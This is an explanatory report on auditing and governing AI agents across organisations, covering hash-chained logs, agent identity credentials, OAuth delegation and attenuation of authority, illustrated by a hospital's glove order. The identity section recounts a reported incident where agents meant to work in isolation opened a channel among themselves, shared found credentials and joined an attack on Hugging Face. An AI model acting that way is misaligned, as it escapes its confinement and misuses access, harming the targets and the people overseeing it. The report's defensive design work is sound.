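A manager who wants to hide the overpayment changes the approval to €9,000. Record 2 should now have the hash 94, but the log still has 4, so anyone who repeats the sums will notice. If the manager changes the 4 to 94, record 3's hash will be wrong, because it should now be 73 instead of 80. In a longer log, every later hash would be wrong too.

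But the manager can also change the 80 to 73. All three hashes are then correct, and the log looks untouched. Only someone who kept the original 80 can tell that the record has changed. The hospital should therefore regularly send its latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as its outside auditor. If it does so every hour, a dishonest manager can rewrite only the records added since the last hash was sent without being detected.

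Signing the log with the hospital's own key doesn't solve this problem, because a manager with access to the key can sign the new version too. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders must still trust the operator if it runs the log itself. The remainder rule is also too weak for real use, since approvals of €6,000 and €6,097 give the same hash. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two records that share a hash.

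### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain protects the records that enter it, but it can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Dai and colleagues tested this weakness by making a harness write false records from the start. The harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. Its hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

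A second record, which the harness didn't write, worked much better. It captured messages between the harness and the model, and what the harness did to its surroundings. Comparing the two records in both directions shows which events the harness's record omits and which events in it never happened. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Careful reading was far less effective, with a panel of human readers noticing 37% on another set of altered records.

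The bank already keeps a second record of the hospital's payments. Each day, the hospital can compare that record with the agent's log and look for payments that appear in only one. The comparison is easier if the agent has its own login. In Zhao's example, an agent's signed log contains three emails, but the mail server delivered four. Because people could use the same account, nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth.

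Zhao therefore allows three verdicts on a claim such as "a person approves every payment": contradicted, supported or undecidable. One payment with no logged approval contradicts the claim if the approval log is complete. Supporting the claim is harder because the auditor must account for every payment. If a server failure has destroyed an hour of approval records, the claim may be undecidable, and the auditor should say which record is missing rather than accuse the hospital of breaking its rule.

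### When several organisations each hold part of the record

Suppose a hospital's wards need 600 boxes of gloves and 6,000 arrive. The hospital has records of the wards' request and the order its agent sent. The distributor has records of the order it received and what it shipped, and the bank has a record of the payment. None of them can show from its own records alone where the extra zero was added.

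*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to join such records. It is a draft with no official standing, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Each organisation would record its own part, using four types of record that cover what people asked for or approved, what agents and services did, who passed authority to whom, and when permissions changed.

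A shared case identifier links the records. The hospital's system creates it, every message about the order carries it, and each organisation copies it into its own log. Each log entry also records the event that led to it, so an investigator can trace the shipment back to the ward's request.

Logs can show events in the wrong order if the organisations' clocks disagree. For example, a buyer might approve a payment at 10:02:11 by the hospital's clock, and the bank might make the payment 10 seconds later. If the bank's clock is 40 seconds behind the hospital's, the bank will record the payment at 10:01:41, before it was approved. EU rules already require trading venues and their members to synchronise their clocks with a common standard, and organisations that exchange agents' records could agree to do the same.

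Signed receipts at each handover help establish the sequence of events and explain the order for 6,000 boxes. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. When the distributor's agent receives the order, it signs a receipt containing the order's hash. If the hash matches an order for 6,000 boxes, the extra zero was already there when the order arrived, but if it matches an order for 600, the mistake happened at the distributor. A receipt that includes an approval's hash must have been created after that approval, even if the recorded times suggest otherwise.

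For important records, Kühlewind and Birkholz would add a receipt from an independent "transparency log", a service that can add entries but not change or remove them. An organisation then can't deny that a record existed or show different histories to different auditors. Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow a cheaper arrangement in which agents send each other copies of their records, though this requires more trust in the companies that run the agents.

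The design can't help if a service refuses to record what it did or if all the operators collude. The hospital can partly protect itself against a refusal by setting its payment system to pay only after the distributor's receipt arrives.

### Privacy, secrecy and retention

The more useful a record is to an investigator, the more it reveals about everyone in it. The hospital's log might contain rival distributors' prices, and a clinical agent's log would contain diagnoses. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that even the shared identifier lets outsiders follow an agent's activity across services, and that the accompanying data can reveal who took part and roughly how large the job was. A distributor could learn which other suppliers the hospital had contacted.

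One proposal is to replace the list of earlier participants at an organisation's boundary with a code that only that organisation can decode. If a hospital did this, a distributor it deals with would learn less, but an investigator would need the hospital's help to follow the trail, and the hospital may be the one under investigation. The hospital could leave a copy of the key with an outside auditor.

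*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each event by default and lets the operator reveal one event at a time. In the dispute over the gloves, the operator could reveal the order for the investigator to check against the hash chain, and leave the competing quotes encrypted. The operator might reveal only the records that help its case, but the sequence numbers show how many others remain encrypted, so the investigator can ask a court or regulator to order their release.

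Logging personal data also conflicts with the GDPR, which limits how long organisations may keep such data and sometimes lets people demand its deletion. Deleting a record would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by chaining hashes of the content instead of the content itself, so the operator can erase the encrypted content and the chain still passes its check. The remaining log proves that the agent made a decision but does not contain the information behind it, so the organisation could no longer explain an old refusal.

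Hashes can leak personal data too. Someone who suspects that a record contains a particular patient's number can hash that number and compare the two hashes. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the value stays secret.

The right retention period depends on how long people have to challenge a decision. Keeping logs for six months would meet the EU AI Act's minimum for deployers, but the logs could be deleted before a rejected applicant sues. US lenders generally have to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months. A hospital or bank could set a retention period for each type of decision and pause deletion when a dispute begins.

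Storage is fairly cheap if the log avoids repetition. Suppose an agent does 400 jobs a day with 30 steps each, and the model receives 500 kilobytes of text at every step. Saving all the text at every step takes about 2.2 terabytes a year. Saving each job's text once and adding 2 kilobytes per step takes about 80 gigabytes. A bank or hospital can afford either, but the larger log contains more copies of sensitive data that thieves could find. Recording also takes little time. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

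### Standards for agents' logs

Common formats would let an investigator read several organisations' records together, but most of the work on them is unfinished. An international standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached the final-draft stage by late August 2026, according to Zhao. A European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. These standards matter because Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not specify most of what a log must contain.

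An IETF working group is drafting AIMS, which covers how agents identify themselves and get permission. A related IETF proposal summarises AIMS's minimum requirements for audit records. The records must show the agent, the person or organisation it acts for, the tool, the requested action and whether the system allowed it. They must also include the time, an identifier that links related records, any information about the agent's security or risk status, and any later correction or withdrawal of permission.

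Zhao points out that this minimum omits the details that determine an action's effect. For example, a log could meet it by recording that an agent asked to send an email and got permission, without recording the recipient. AIMS requires tamper-evident records, but Zhao also wants standards to name a second writer for every type of consequential action. A second writer seems more valuable than tamper evidence, since the false records in Dai and colleagues' work passed a tamper check. Another IETF draft would require evidence that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation.

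Work on records that cross organisational boundaries is at an earlier stage. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (May 2026) asked the IETF to consider forming a working group on the subject. Kühlewind's September draft with Birkholz was still a personal submission, with placeholder field names in its sample records. In the United States, Booth and colleagues asked in February how to link an agent's action to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny either. Signed receipts could be part of the answer, but only if the distributor can tell whose agent sent the order and the hospital can tell whose key signed the receipt.

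## How can an agent prove who it is to another organisation?

The distributor's agent receives an order for 600 boxes of gloves in the hospital's name. Before shipping €6,000 of goods on credit, the distributor wants to be sure that the hospital's agent sent the order. The name doesn't prove this, because anyone can type it. The hospital's IT department can look up which agents it runs, but the distributor has no access to the hospital's systems.

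### Why shared passwords and keys fail

The quickest way to give the agent access to the distributor's ordering site is to lend it a buyer's password. If the buyer and the agent each place an order, the distributor sees two orders from the same person, and the buyer can later deny either one. The distributor can't set a lower limit for the agent than for the buyer, or lock the agent out without locking out the buyer. NIST describes this kind of sharing as common and especially harmful where nobody should be able to deny a transaction afterwards, as in finance and health care.

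Software often uses an API key instead, a long secret string that it sends with each request. A key distinguishes programs from people, but the receiver learns only that the sender has the key. If three of the hospital's agents share one, the distributor can't tell which of them ordered the gloves. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

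Keys also leak. NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one, including an agent, can use it. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* recounts an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. According to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation set up a channel between themselves, and around 700 joined the attack. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information. If a credential works for whoever holds it, the receiving system can't detect that the holder has changed.

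A partial remedy is to tie each token to a secret key that never leaves the agent's software. The software signs every request with that key, so a thief can't use a stolen token without also stealing the key. NIST recommends a standard for this called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which it says would defeat many token thefts.

### Four things an identity can refer to

Giving each agent its own credential raises the question of what exactly the credential identifies. Otsuka and colleagues separate four possibilities.

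| What the identity refers to | What good evidence can prove | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| **Model**: the trained system | That two copies of the model are the same | Who is running it, or with what instructions |
| **Configured agent**: the model with its instructions, tools and credentials | That the configuration matches a registered version | That no hidden instruction has hijacked the agent since it started |
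| **Running process**: one copy of the software on a particular machine | That a program the hospital recognises sent the order | What the program will do next |
| **Delegated authority**: permission from a person or organisation | That the hospital allowed the agent to order gloves | That this order is the one the hospital wanted |

A distributor deciding whether to ship mainly needs to know about the running process and its authority. The model's identity is of little use to the distributor, because a thief can rent the same model the hospital uses. An investigator who later asks why the agent ordered ten times too many gloves will care much more about the model and its instructions.

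Evidence about the model is also the hardest to get. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training, intended uses and test results, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that a card provides no technical guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes.

Unlike employees, agents can also be copied. If the hospital starts 20 copies of its purchasing agent, it has to decide whether they share an identity. Booth and colleagues asked in their concept paper whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. SpruceID, which sells identity software, favours a lasting identity tied to the organisation, with permissions that expire after each task. That seems right for the purchasing agent, because the distributor can follow the agent's history even when the hospital changes what the agent may buy. Each copy still needs its own number so that the hospital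 can tell from the logs which one made a mistake.

### An identity check between two agents

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for identifying running processes. The hospital sets up an issuer, a program that certifies the identity of its other software. When the purchasing agent starts, the issuer checks it from outside, looking at details such as which machine it is on and which program file it came from. If these match the hospital's register, the issuer gives the agent a credential with a name and a public key. The agent keeps the matching private key, which it uses to sign.

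The credential might expire after an hour, and the software would renew it automatically. Nobody has to store a password in a file, and a stolen credential soon stops working. The language model never has access to the private key, so an attacker can't get it to reveal the key in an email.

To place the order, the agent's software signs the content of the message, its destination, the time and a number it will never reuse. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, specifies how to sign chosen parts of a web request. The distributor then makes four checks before its agent acts on the order.

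| Check | What the distributor looks for | What this stops |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | It matches the order and the public key in the credential | Someone changing 600 boxes to 6,000 on the way |
| Issuer | An issuer that the distributor trusts signed the credential | A thief making a credential in the hospital's name |
| Status | The credential is in date and the hospital hasn't withdrawn it | Orders from an agent that the hospital retired last week |
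| Freshness | The order is addressed to this distributor and its number is new | A thief resending yesterday's order |

The distributor signs its reply in the same way. The hospital needs proof of identity at least as much as the distributor does, since a false invoice could direct the hospital's payment to a thief.

This depends on the distributor having the right public key for the hospital's issuer. One hospital and one distributor could easily exchange keys when they sign a supply contract, but 500 hospitals and 40 distributors would need up to 20,000 exchanges. With a common authority, they would need only 540 enrolments, but somebody would have to run the authority, as discussed in a later section. WIMSE, an IETF working group, is developing standards for carrying the identities of running software between systems.

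The issuer's signing key is the most valuable thing to steal. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* describes an attack in which foreign hackers used a stolen commercial signing key to forge tokens, then took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. Short expiry times don't stop this, because the thief can keep making new credentials. Every organisation that trusts the key has to stop accepting it, so the hospital needs a quick way to warn all its suppliers.

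In their comparison of standards and guidance, Otsuka and colleagues rate only SPIFFE and WIMSE as ready for use. They judge that SAML, an older standard for logging in to many services with one account, fails for agents because it relies on a person using a browser. The commercial products they looked at use incompatible credentials and trust different issuers. Payment companies are also building their own systems. In October 2025, Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol for agents that make payments, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity*. The hospital's agent could therefore have a valid credential that the distributor's systems can't read.

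A genuine agent misled by prompt injection will pass all four checks. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports a related concern from Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells identity checks, that agents may authenticate properly even though nobody has verified what their users intended.

### From a running program to a company

The distributor can't invoice a running process, so it needs to connect the process to a legal entity. A name alone may not identify that entity, because several hospitals could be called St Mary's.

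Finance already uses the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies one organisation. A public database lists the official name, address and registration details for each LEI. Since 2018, EU investment firms have needed an LEI from most corporate clients before trading for them, so many banks and companies are used to the system.

LEIs are public, so quoting the hospital's code does not prove that an agent acts for the hospital. The hospital also needs a verifiable credential, which is a digitally signed statement whose signature recipients can check themselves. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees LEIs, has created a version called the vLEI. An approved issuer checks the hospital and the people who represent it, then signs a credential that links the hospital's LEI to a key the hospital controls. The hospital can use that key to sign a statement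 naming the SPIFFE issuer that vouches for its agents. The distributor can then trace the order from the agent to the hospital's SPIFFE issuer, and then to the hospital's LEI.

A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) doesn't show that a hospital can pay or that it has a licence to buy controlled drugs. A regulator could issue a separate credential for the licence. Most patients can't get an LEI, so their agents need another method.

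Domain names are a cheaper alternative. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists a proposal from GoDaddy, which sells domain names, for a naming service that ties agents to them. Any organisation with a website could take part immediately. But a domain only shows who controls a web address, and a fraudster can register one that differs from a hospital's by one letter.

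### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

Chan and colleagues define identity binding as authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. The chain from the glove order to the hospital's LEI is one example. They compare binding to the licence plates and registries that connect cars to drivers. They want binding to be possible, but not necessarily compulsory.

An agent can have several such links. Chan and colleagues suggest that, besides the buyer who uses the agent, the managers who review its actions and the buyer's employer might bear some responsibility. An insurer could also be linked to the agent. Binding could also provide evidence that an agent made a contract for a particular principal, which matters if the hospital later refuses to pay for the gloves.

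Criminals will try to avoid being linked to their agents. Chan and colleagues give the example of tagging an agent's internet phone calls with the identity of whoever controls it, to discourage scams. They acknowledge that people can strip out identity data and may be able to remove watermarks. Tags would therefore do little to discourage scams unless phone companies blocked or flagged untagged calls.

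In their scheme, certification covers claims about the agent itself, such as what data it collects, which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has. Someone has to make these claims, verify them and withdraw them when they stop being true. An agent ID identifies one instance of an agent and brings its certificates together. The purchasing agent's ID might contain its instance number, a link to the hospital's LEI and a certificate that it has no access to patient records.

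Chan and colleagues suggest that certification systems could warn others away from agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without secure connections. This would give developers a reason to get certified. The comparison works less well for claims about an agent's behaviour, because a browser can check for a secure connection on every visit, while the distributor would be relying on tests that someone else did months earlier.

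Feng and colleagues propose a more specialised document, the autonomy certificate, which a third party would issue to an agent's developer to tell other developers and agents how the agent behaves. The distributor might accept larger orders from an agent certified to seek approval for consequential actions than from one whose user only observes. It should also ask whether a person or another agent gives the approvals. Most benchmarks can't provide the evidence for this certificate, because they measure how well an agent finishes tasks alone. Feng and colleagues therefore want tests in which a user works with the agent.

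### How far to trust a certificate

An agent can respond differently to the same input, so no finite set of tests can establish what it will always do. If a testing body runs the purchasing agent 1,000 times without an unauthorised payment, the rule of thumb applied to Utah's pilot puts the upper limit on the rate of unauthorised payments at 0.3%. At 400 jobs a day, that could mean more than one a day. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the testers would need 300,000 runs without a failure. The result would also apply only to jobs like those in the tests, and an attacker will look for a kind of job the tests didn't cover.

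The agent may also change after the tests, because the hospital rewrites the agent's instructions or adds a tool, or because the supplier updates the model. The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, calls one version of this problem "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its levels of trust and authorisation stay the same. A certificate could lapse whenever any part of the configuration changes. But if the hospital edits the instructions every week and certification takes a month, the agent will never have a valid certificate. Allowing minor changes would avoid that, but would lead to arguments about which changes are minor. An extra sentence telling the agent to "settle urgent invoices first" might look minor but greatly change how it treats a fake invoice marked urgent.

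The hospital's issuer could automate some of this checking by comparing a hash of the agent's instructions and tool list with that of the certified version, and refusing a credential if they differ. It couldn't check a model on a supplier's servers this way, because the hospital never sees the model's files. It would have to rely on the supplier's assurance that the model hadn't changed.

Certificates are more useful for controls outside the model. An inspector can confirm that the payment tool rejects payments over €10,000 and that the agent's account can't open patient records. These limits hold however the model responds to a particular invoice, but the inspector still has to make sure nobody changes them later. A sensible certificate would focus on these limits and on who is responsible for the agent. It could also give test results, with their date and the exact version tested, as measurements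 rather than guarantees.

Otsuka and colleagues go further and define AI identity as the continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what others observe it doing. In practice, the distributor should keep checking the agent's behaviour after its credentials pass. If a hospital that normally orders 600 boxes suddenly orders 6,000, the distributor should phone a buyer at the hospital, even if the signature is valid.

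### NIST's ten tenets

NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presents the ten principles that NIST published on 27 October 2026 for systems that manage agents' identities. Because of the same executive order that changed the OCC's wording, NIST now writes "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI, so ordinary AI agents appear as "SI agents" on the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

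Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes what the tenets require when taken together.

| Requirement | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| Each agent has an accountable identity of its own, separate from the people and systems it works for | The purchasing agent never logs in as a buyer |
| Others can trace the agent to whoever launched it | The agent's record names the buyer who started it |
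| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | The agent can read bids while it compares them, and the hospital can cut it off at any time |
| People become involved when the stakes rise | A buyer confirms the first payment to a new supplier |
| What the agent may do is kept separate from what it decides to try | The payment system applies the €10,000 cap whatever the model requests |
| Access decisions are deterministic | The same request under the same rules always gets the same answer |
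| A tamper-evident record, which the agent can't alter, covers its actions | The log is on a system that the agent can't write to directly |

The tenets are meant to work together, and organisations should apply them according to the risk of what an agent does and can access. For example, preventing a confused-deputy attack requires combining delegation controls, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic decisions. NIST also states that "guardrails alone are insufficient", which matches the evidence that instructions and model judges sometimes fail.

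NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Its project is meant to close the gap through laboratory demonstrations and a practice guide. Ryan Galluzzo, who works on the project, said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts this kind of work. A hospital can use the tenets as a checklist for its own systems, but it can't yet buy one standard product that satisfies them all, or expect a distributor to have one.

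People disagree about whether to extend existing identity standards or start again. Galluzzo said that most respondents to NIST preferred to extend them. The Technology Policy Institute, summarising filings to NIST, likewise found a consensus that the agency's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that because agents have no body, can be copied and behave unpredictably, they need an identity system designed from first principles.

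Existing methods seem good enough for the distributor's most immediate need, which is to check that the hospital's software sent this order. Copying is manageable because each running copy of the agent can have its own short-lived key. Unpredictable behaviour is a much harder problem, but designing a new system wouldn't make a model's next action any easier to certify. The case for a new system is stronger when authority passes through a chain of agents, which the next section covers.

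### Accountability without constant tracking

The tenets cover consumers' agents as well as organisations' agents. Consumers' agents are harder to identify, according to NIST's August post. A pharmacy, for example, has little or no control over how a patient's agent identifies itself, and if the patient has shared a password with the agent, the pharmacy may mistake the agent for the patient. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is looking at ways to give agents their own credentials tied to their users, but this work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy to use.

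Better identification could also harm patients by exposing private information. A patient whose agent compares prices for an HIV drug has good reason not to give ten pharmacies their name. Leaving out the name isn't enough if the agent shows the same ID everywhere, because the pharmacies could combine their records into a profile. If one visit revealed the patient's name, the pharmacies could then connect it to all the other visits.

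Complete anonymity also harms people. Chan and colleagues warn of Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many false identities to undermine a system. Someone with 10,000 anonymous agents could book every vaccination appointment in a city and resell them. A patient cheated by an anonymous agent would not know whom to sue.

Chan and colleagues point out that linking an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the person's name. The name could be available only to authorised parties, for example when someone takes legal action. Other parties might learn only that a real person is responsible. A trusted intermediary could hold the identities.

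For example, an intermediary might check a patient's identity once and give their agent a different code for each pharmacy. One pharmacy sees 4817 and another sees 9032, so they can't match their records by code. If the patient starts 50 more agents, the first pharmacy sees 4817 for all of them and can limit them to one appointment in total. A court that finds evidence of fraud can order the intermediary to reveal the patient's name.

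This protects patients better than a public ID, but the intermediary then holds a list that thieves and governments may want, so it should keep as little as possible about which pharmacies each agent visits. Getting a name through a court can take months, by which time the money may be gone. An insurer that had agreed to accept liability for the agent could compensate the victim straight away and seek the money from the user later. Technology can't settle who is authorised to ask for a name, or whether that includes a foreign police force.

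How much an agent reveals should depend on what it is doing. A patient's agent doesn't need to identify itself to read a public price list, but a pharmacy needs the patient's name to fill a prescription. The hospital might want to ask for quotes without giving its name, in case a distributor that knows the hospital is running out of gloves raises the price. Some verifiable credentials let the holder reveal only chosen facts, so the hospital's agent could first prove that it represents a licensed hospital and give the name when it orders. The distributor could still work out which hospital is asking if the quote is for delivery to a town with only one.

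## How can permission pass between organisations' agents?

A distributor that has verified the hospital's agent still doesn't know what the hospital allows that agent to buy. The agent has to present its permission in a form that the distributor can check and the agent can't expand. This is fairly easy when one person authorises one agent, but harder when that agent passes part of its authority to an agent at another company, which then passes part of that to an agent at a third.

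### Delegation in one step

OAuth is the standard that many websites use to let a program into a person's account without sharing the password. Suppose a hospital buyer has an account on the distributor's ordering site and wants the purchasing agent to use it. The agent's software sends the buyer to the distributor's authorisation server, a program that issues permissions. The buyer logs in, sees what access the agent is requesting and approves it. The server then issues an access token, which the agent's software attaches to each order.

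*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for swapping one token for another, describes two ways the token can present the agent, called impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the agent is indistinguishable from the buyer to any system that receives the token. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both the agent and the buyer. Impersonation is still safer than lending the agent a password, because the token can expire and can cover only part of the account, but it hides the agent's part in an order just as a shared password does.

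A delegation token for the glove order might contain these fields.

| Field | What it gives | In the glove order |
|---|---|---|
| iss | Who issued the token | The distributor's authorisation server |
| sub | The person the agent acts for | The hospital's buyer |
| act | Who is acting now | The purchasing agent |
| aud | Which service may accept the token | The distributor's ordering system |
| authorization_details | What the agent may do | Order gloves, up to €10,000 |
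| exp | When the token expires | In ten minutes |

The ordering system checks the token without involving the agent's language model. It verifies the server's signature, then refuses the order if the token has expired, names another service or doesn't cover what the agent is requesting.

A token can also name in advance who may act for the buyer. If the hospital lists only the purchasing agent, the authorisation server can refuse a different agent that finds the buyer's token and tries to exchange it for one of its own.

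*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth with agent-specific credentials, so that a service can check both the agent and the person who authorised it. OAuth seems the right place to start, since banks and large companies already run OAuth servers.

### Authority that shrinks along a chain

Suppose the hospital also uses a procurement company, whose agent negotiates with distributors. On Monday, the finance director authorises the purchasing agent to spend up to €20,000 on gloves by Friday. The purchasing agent asks the procurement company's agent to find some. That agent finds 840 boxes at €10 each and asks the bank's agent to pay.

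| Step | Agent | What it may do | Until | Further handovers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hospital's purchasing agent | Buy and pay for gloves from approved suppliers, up to €20,000 | Friday, 5 p.m. | 2 |
| 1 | Procurement company's agent | Buy and pay for gloves from three of those suppliers, up to €10,000 | Thursday, 5 p.m. | 1 |
| 2 | Bank's agent | Make one payment of €8,400 to one supplier for one invoice | Thursday, 10.10 a.m. | 0 |

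Attenuation is the rule that each delegation may narrow authority but never widen it. If S(k) is the set of actions allowed at step k, the rule is

S(k+1) ⊆ S(k).

At each step, an agent may therefore do only what was allowed at the step before. The expiry time must never move later, and the number of further handovers allowed must fall by at least one each time. The bank's agent has no handovers left, so it can't pass the payment to anyone else.

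Attenuation limits the damage if an attacker hijacks an agent partway along the delegation chain. An attacker who controls the procurement company's agent can misspend up to €10,000, but only at three suppliers the hospital has approved, so they can't send the money to their own account.

Limiting the depth of a delegation chain is useful because each extra agent is another that somebody could hijack and another to investigate after a mistake. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that organisations set a maximum depth for chains they control. It accepts that this may be impossible with outside agents, and advises at least limiting how much authority those agents receive and for how long.

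### Two agents, one budget

Suppose the purchasing agent starts two sub-agents to get a faster result, and gives each its full authority to spend the €20,000. Neither sub-agent can do anything that the purchasing agent couldn't, so both delegations satisfy attenuation, but together the sub-agents can spend €40,000.

The formula misses this because it compares what each agent may do, one agent at a time. The finance director's limit applies to a sum:

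total spending by all agents under this authority ≤ €20,000.

The hospital's other limits might not help. Four orders of €10,000 would each be within the cap on a single order, and their total of €40,000 would not exceed the 24-hour spending limit on the hospital's account.

One remedy is to split the €20,000, for example €12,000 for one sub-agent and €8,000 for the other. Each supplier can then check a token without contacting anyone else. But if the first sub-agent finds nothing and the second finds the gloves for €8,400, the purchase fails even though the whole €20,000 is unspent.

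The alternative is a shared running total, like the one in the hospital's own payment check. Both sub-agents can then draw on the whole budget, but this works only if every payment is checked against the same total. If the sub-agents pay through different banks, neither bank can see what the other has paid. A simple solution is for the hospital to move €20,000 into a separate account with no overdraft and let the sub-agents pay only from there, so that the account balance serves as the running total.

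A token can't keep the running total itself, because a copy of a token is as valid as the original. Even the permission for one payment of €8,400 could produce two payments if the bank kept no record of using it. In *Transaction Tokens*, Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) describe the usual defence, which is for a service to record each transaction's number and refuse repeats. They warn that this may not be feasible when several copies of the service run without shared records. A running total would also fail if those copies didn't share records.

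### Crossing from one organisation to another

The hospital's authorisation server can't issue tokens for the distributor's systems, and the distributor wouldn't want it to. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for each organisation to keep control of access to its own systems.

The purchasing agent asks the hospital's server for a grant, a short-lived signed statement addressed to the distributor's server, and then presents it to the distributor's server. That server checks the hospital's signature, applies its own rules and issues an access token, which the agent uses to order. If the distributor needs to involve a carrier, the same process can repeat between the distributor and the carrier.

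Each server can change what it passes on. If the buyer has a different username at the distributor, one of the servers translates it. The hospital can also leave out information the distributor doesn't need. In an example from Schwenkschuster and colleagues, a bank tells a payment company a customer's transaction limit but not that the customer has a premium account. They recommend addressing each grant to a single server, so that the distributor can't present the hospital's grant to a third organisation.

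They don't define a format for the permissions themselves, and the two organisations have to agree on what each permission means. Suppose the hospital authorises €10,000 including tax, but the distributor interprets the limit as excluding tax at 20%. The agent can then spend €12,000 including tax, even though every signature is valid.

The distributor also can't judge whether each earlier step narrowed the authority. A token may list the agents that previously held the authority, but under Jones and colleagues' standard those entries are "informational only", and a service must not base its decision on them. The list helps an investigator afterwards, but at the time of the order the distributor has to trust that every server along the way handled its step correctly.

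The method is close to becoming a published standard. The IETF's leadership has approved it, and in August 2026 it was in the editor's queue. It already works in some products. The IETF's approval notice lists many implementations, including Keycloak, an open-source login server. Two organisations still need to exchange keys before they can use it.

### What each tool adds

No single tool handles the whole glove purchase. Each one solves a different part.

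| Tool | What it adds | What it lacks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Swaps a token for one that can be narrower and can name the agent | Doesn't guarantee narrowing, or cancel new tokens with the old one | IETF standard, 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Exact details, such as an amount and a payee | A shared vocabulary and a running total | IETF standard, 2023 |
| Transaction Tokens | Keep the details of a request fixed as it moves through one organisation's systems | Validity outside that organisation | IETF draft; in August 2026 the working group had agreed on it but not yet submitted it for approval |
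| AuthZEN | A common way for a system to ask a separate service whether to allow an action | The rules themselves, and a way to carry permission elsewhere | Final OpenID Foundation specification, 2026 |
| Proof-of-possession tokens (DPoP) | Make a stolen token useless without the agent's secret key | Protection when an attacker hijacks the agent that has the key | IETF standard, 2023 |
| Capability tokens | Let the holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer | A running total and one agreed format | In use in several competing formats |

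Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, are the most immediately useful for the hospital. Ordinary OAuth permissions are short labels such as "place orders", with no field for an amount. With the extension, a token can specify €8,400, one account and one invoice. The distributor and the bank still have to agree on the names and meanings of those fields.

Transaction Tokens work inside one organisation. At the bank, a payment may go through a fraud check, a ledger and a payment system, and an attacker who controls one of them could change the amount before passing it to the next. A signed Transaction Token carries the original €8,400 through all of them. Tulshibagwale and colleagues require that a new token never allow more than the one it came from, and that the issuing service refuse a request if it can't tell what the old token allowed. But they let the new token last longer than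 the old one, which breaks the rule that expiry never moves later.

Capability tokens, such as the macaroons Google researchers introduced in 2014, handle attenuation most neatly. The issuer gives the purchasing agent a token that ends in a secret code. To narrow the token, the agent adds a line such as "at most €8,400" and uses the old code and that line to calculate a new code. It then passes on the longer token with only the new code. The recipient can add further lines but can't remove the agent's, because it never had the old code. The agent can do this without contacting the hospital's server, which makes the shared-budget problem worse, because the agent can create a hundred such tokens with nobody counting them.

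These tools also describe agents in different ways. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards have no consistent way to show who is acting for whom across token types. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends Transaction Tokens to cover agents. Both are individual proposals without official standing. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) puts the number of such drafts for the IETF's OAuth group alone at more than 70. A hospital that builds on one of them now may have to rebuild later. Token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests are safer choices because they are finished standards.

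### What MCP and A2A leave to others

Two protocols carry much of the traffic between agents and other systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents send each other tasks. Neither protocol settles how permission passes along a chain of agents.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) uses OAuth for the first step. The agent's software gets a token from an authorisation server and presents it to the tool's server. The protocol doesn't specify how the authorisation server works, and WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, points out that authorisation is optional. A tool can therefore comply with the protocol without checking any permissions.

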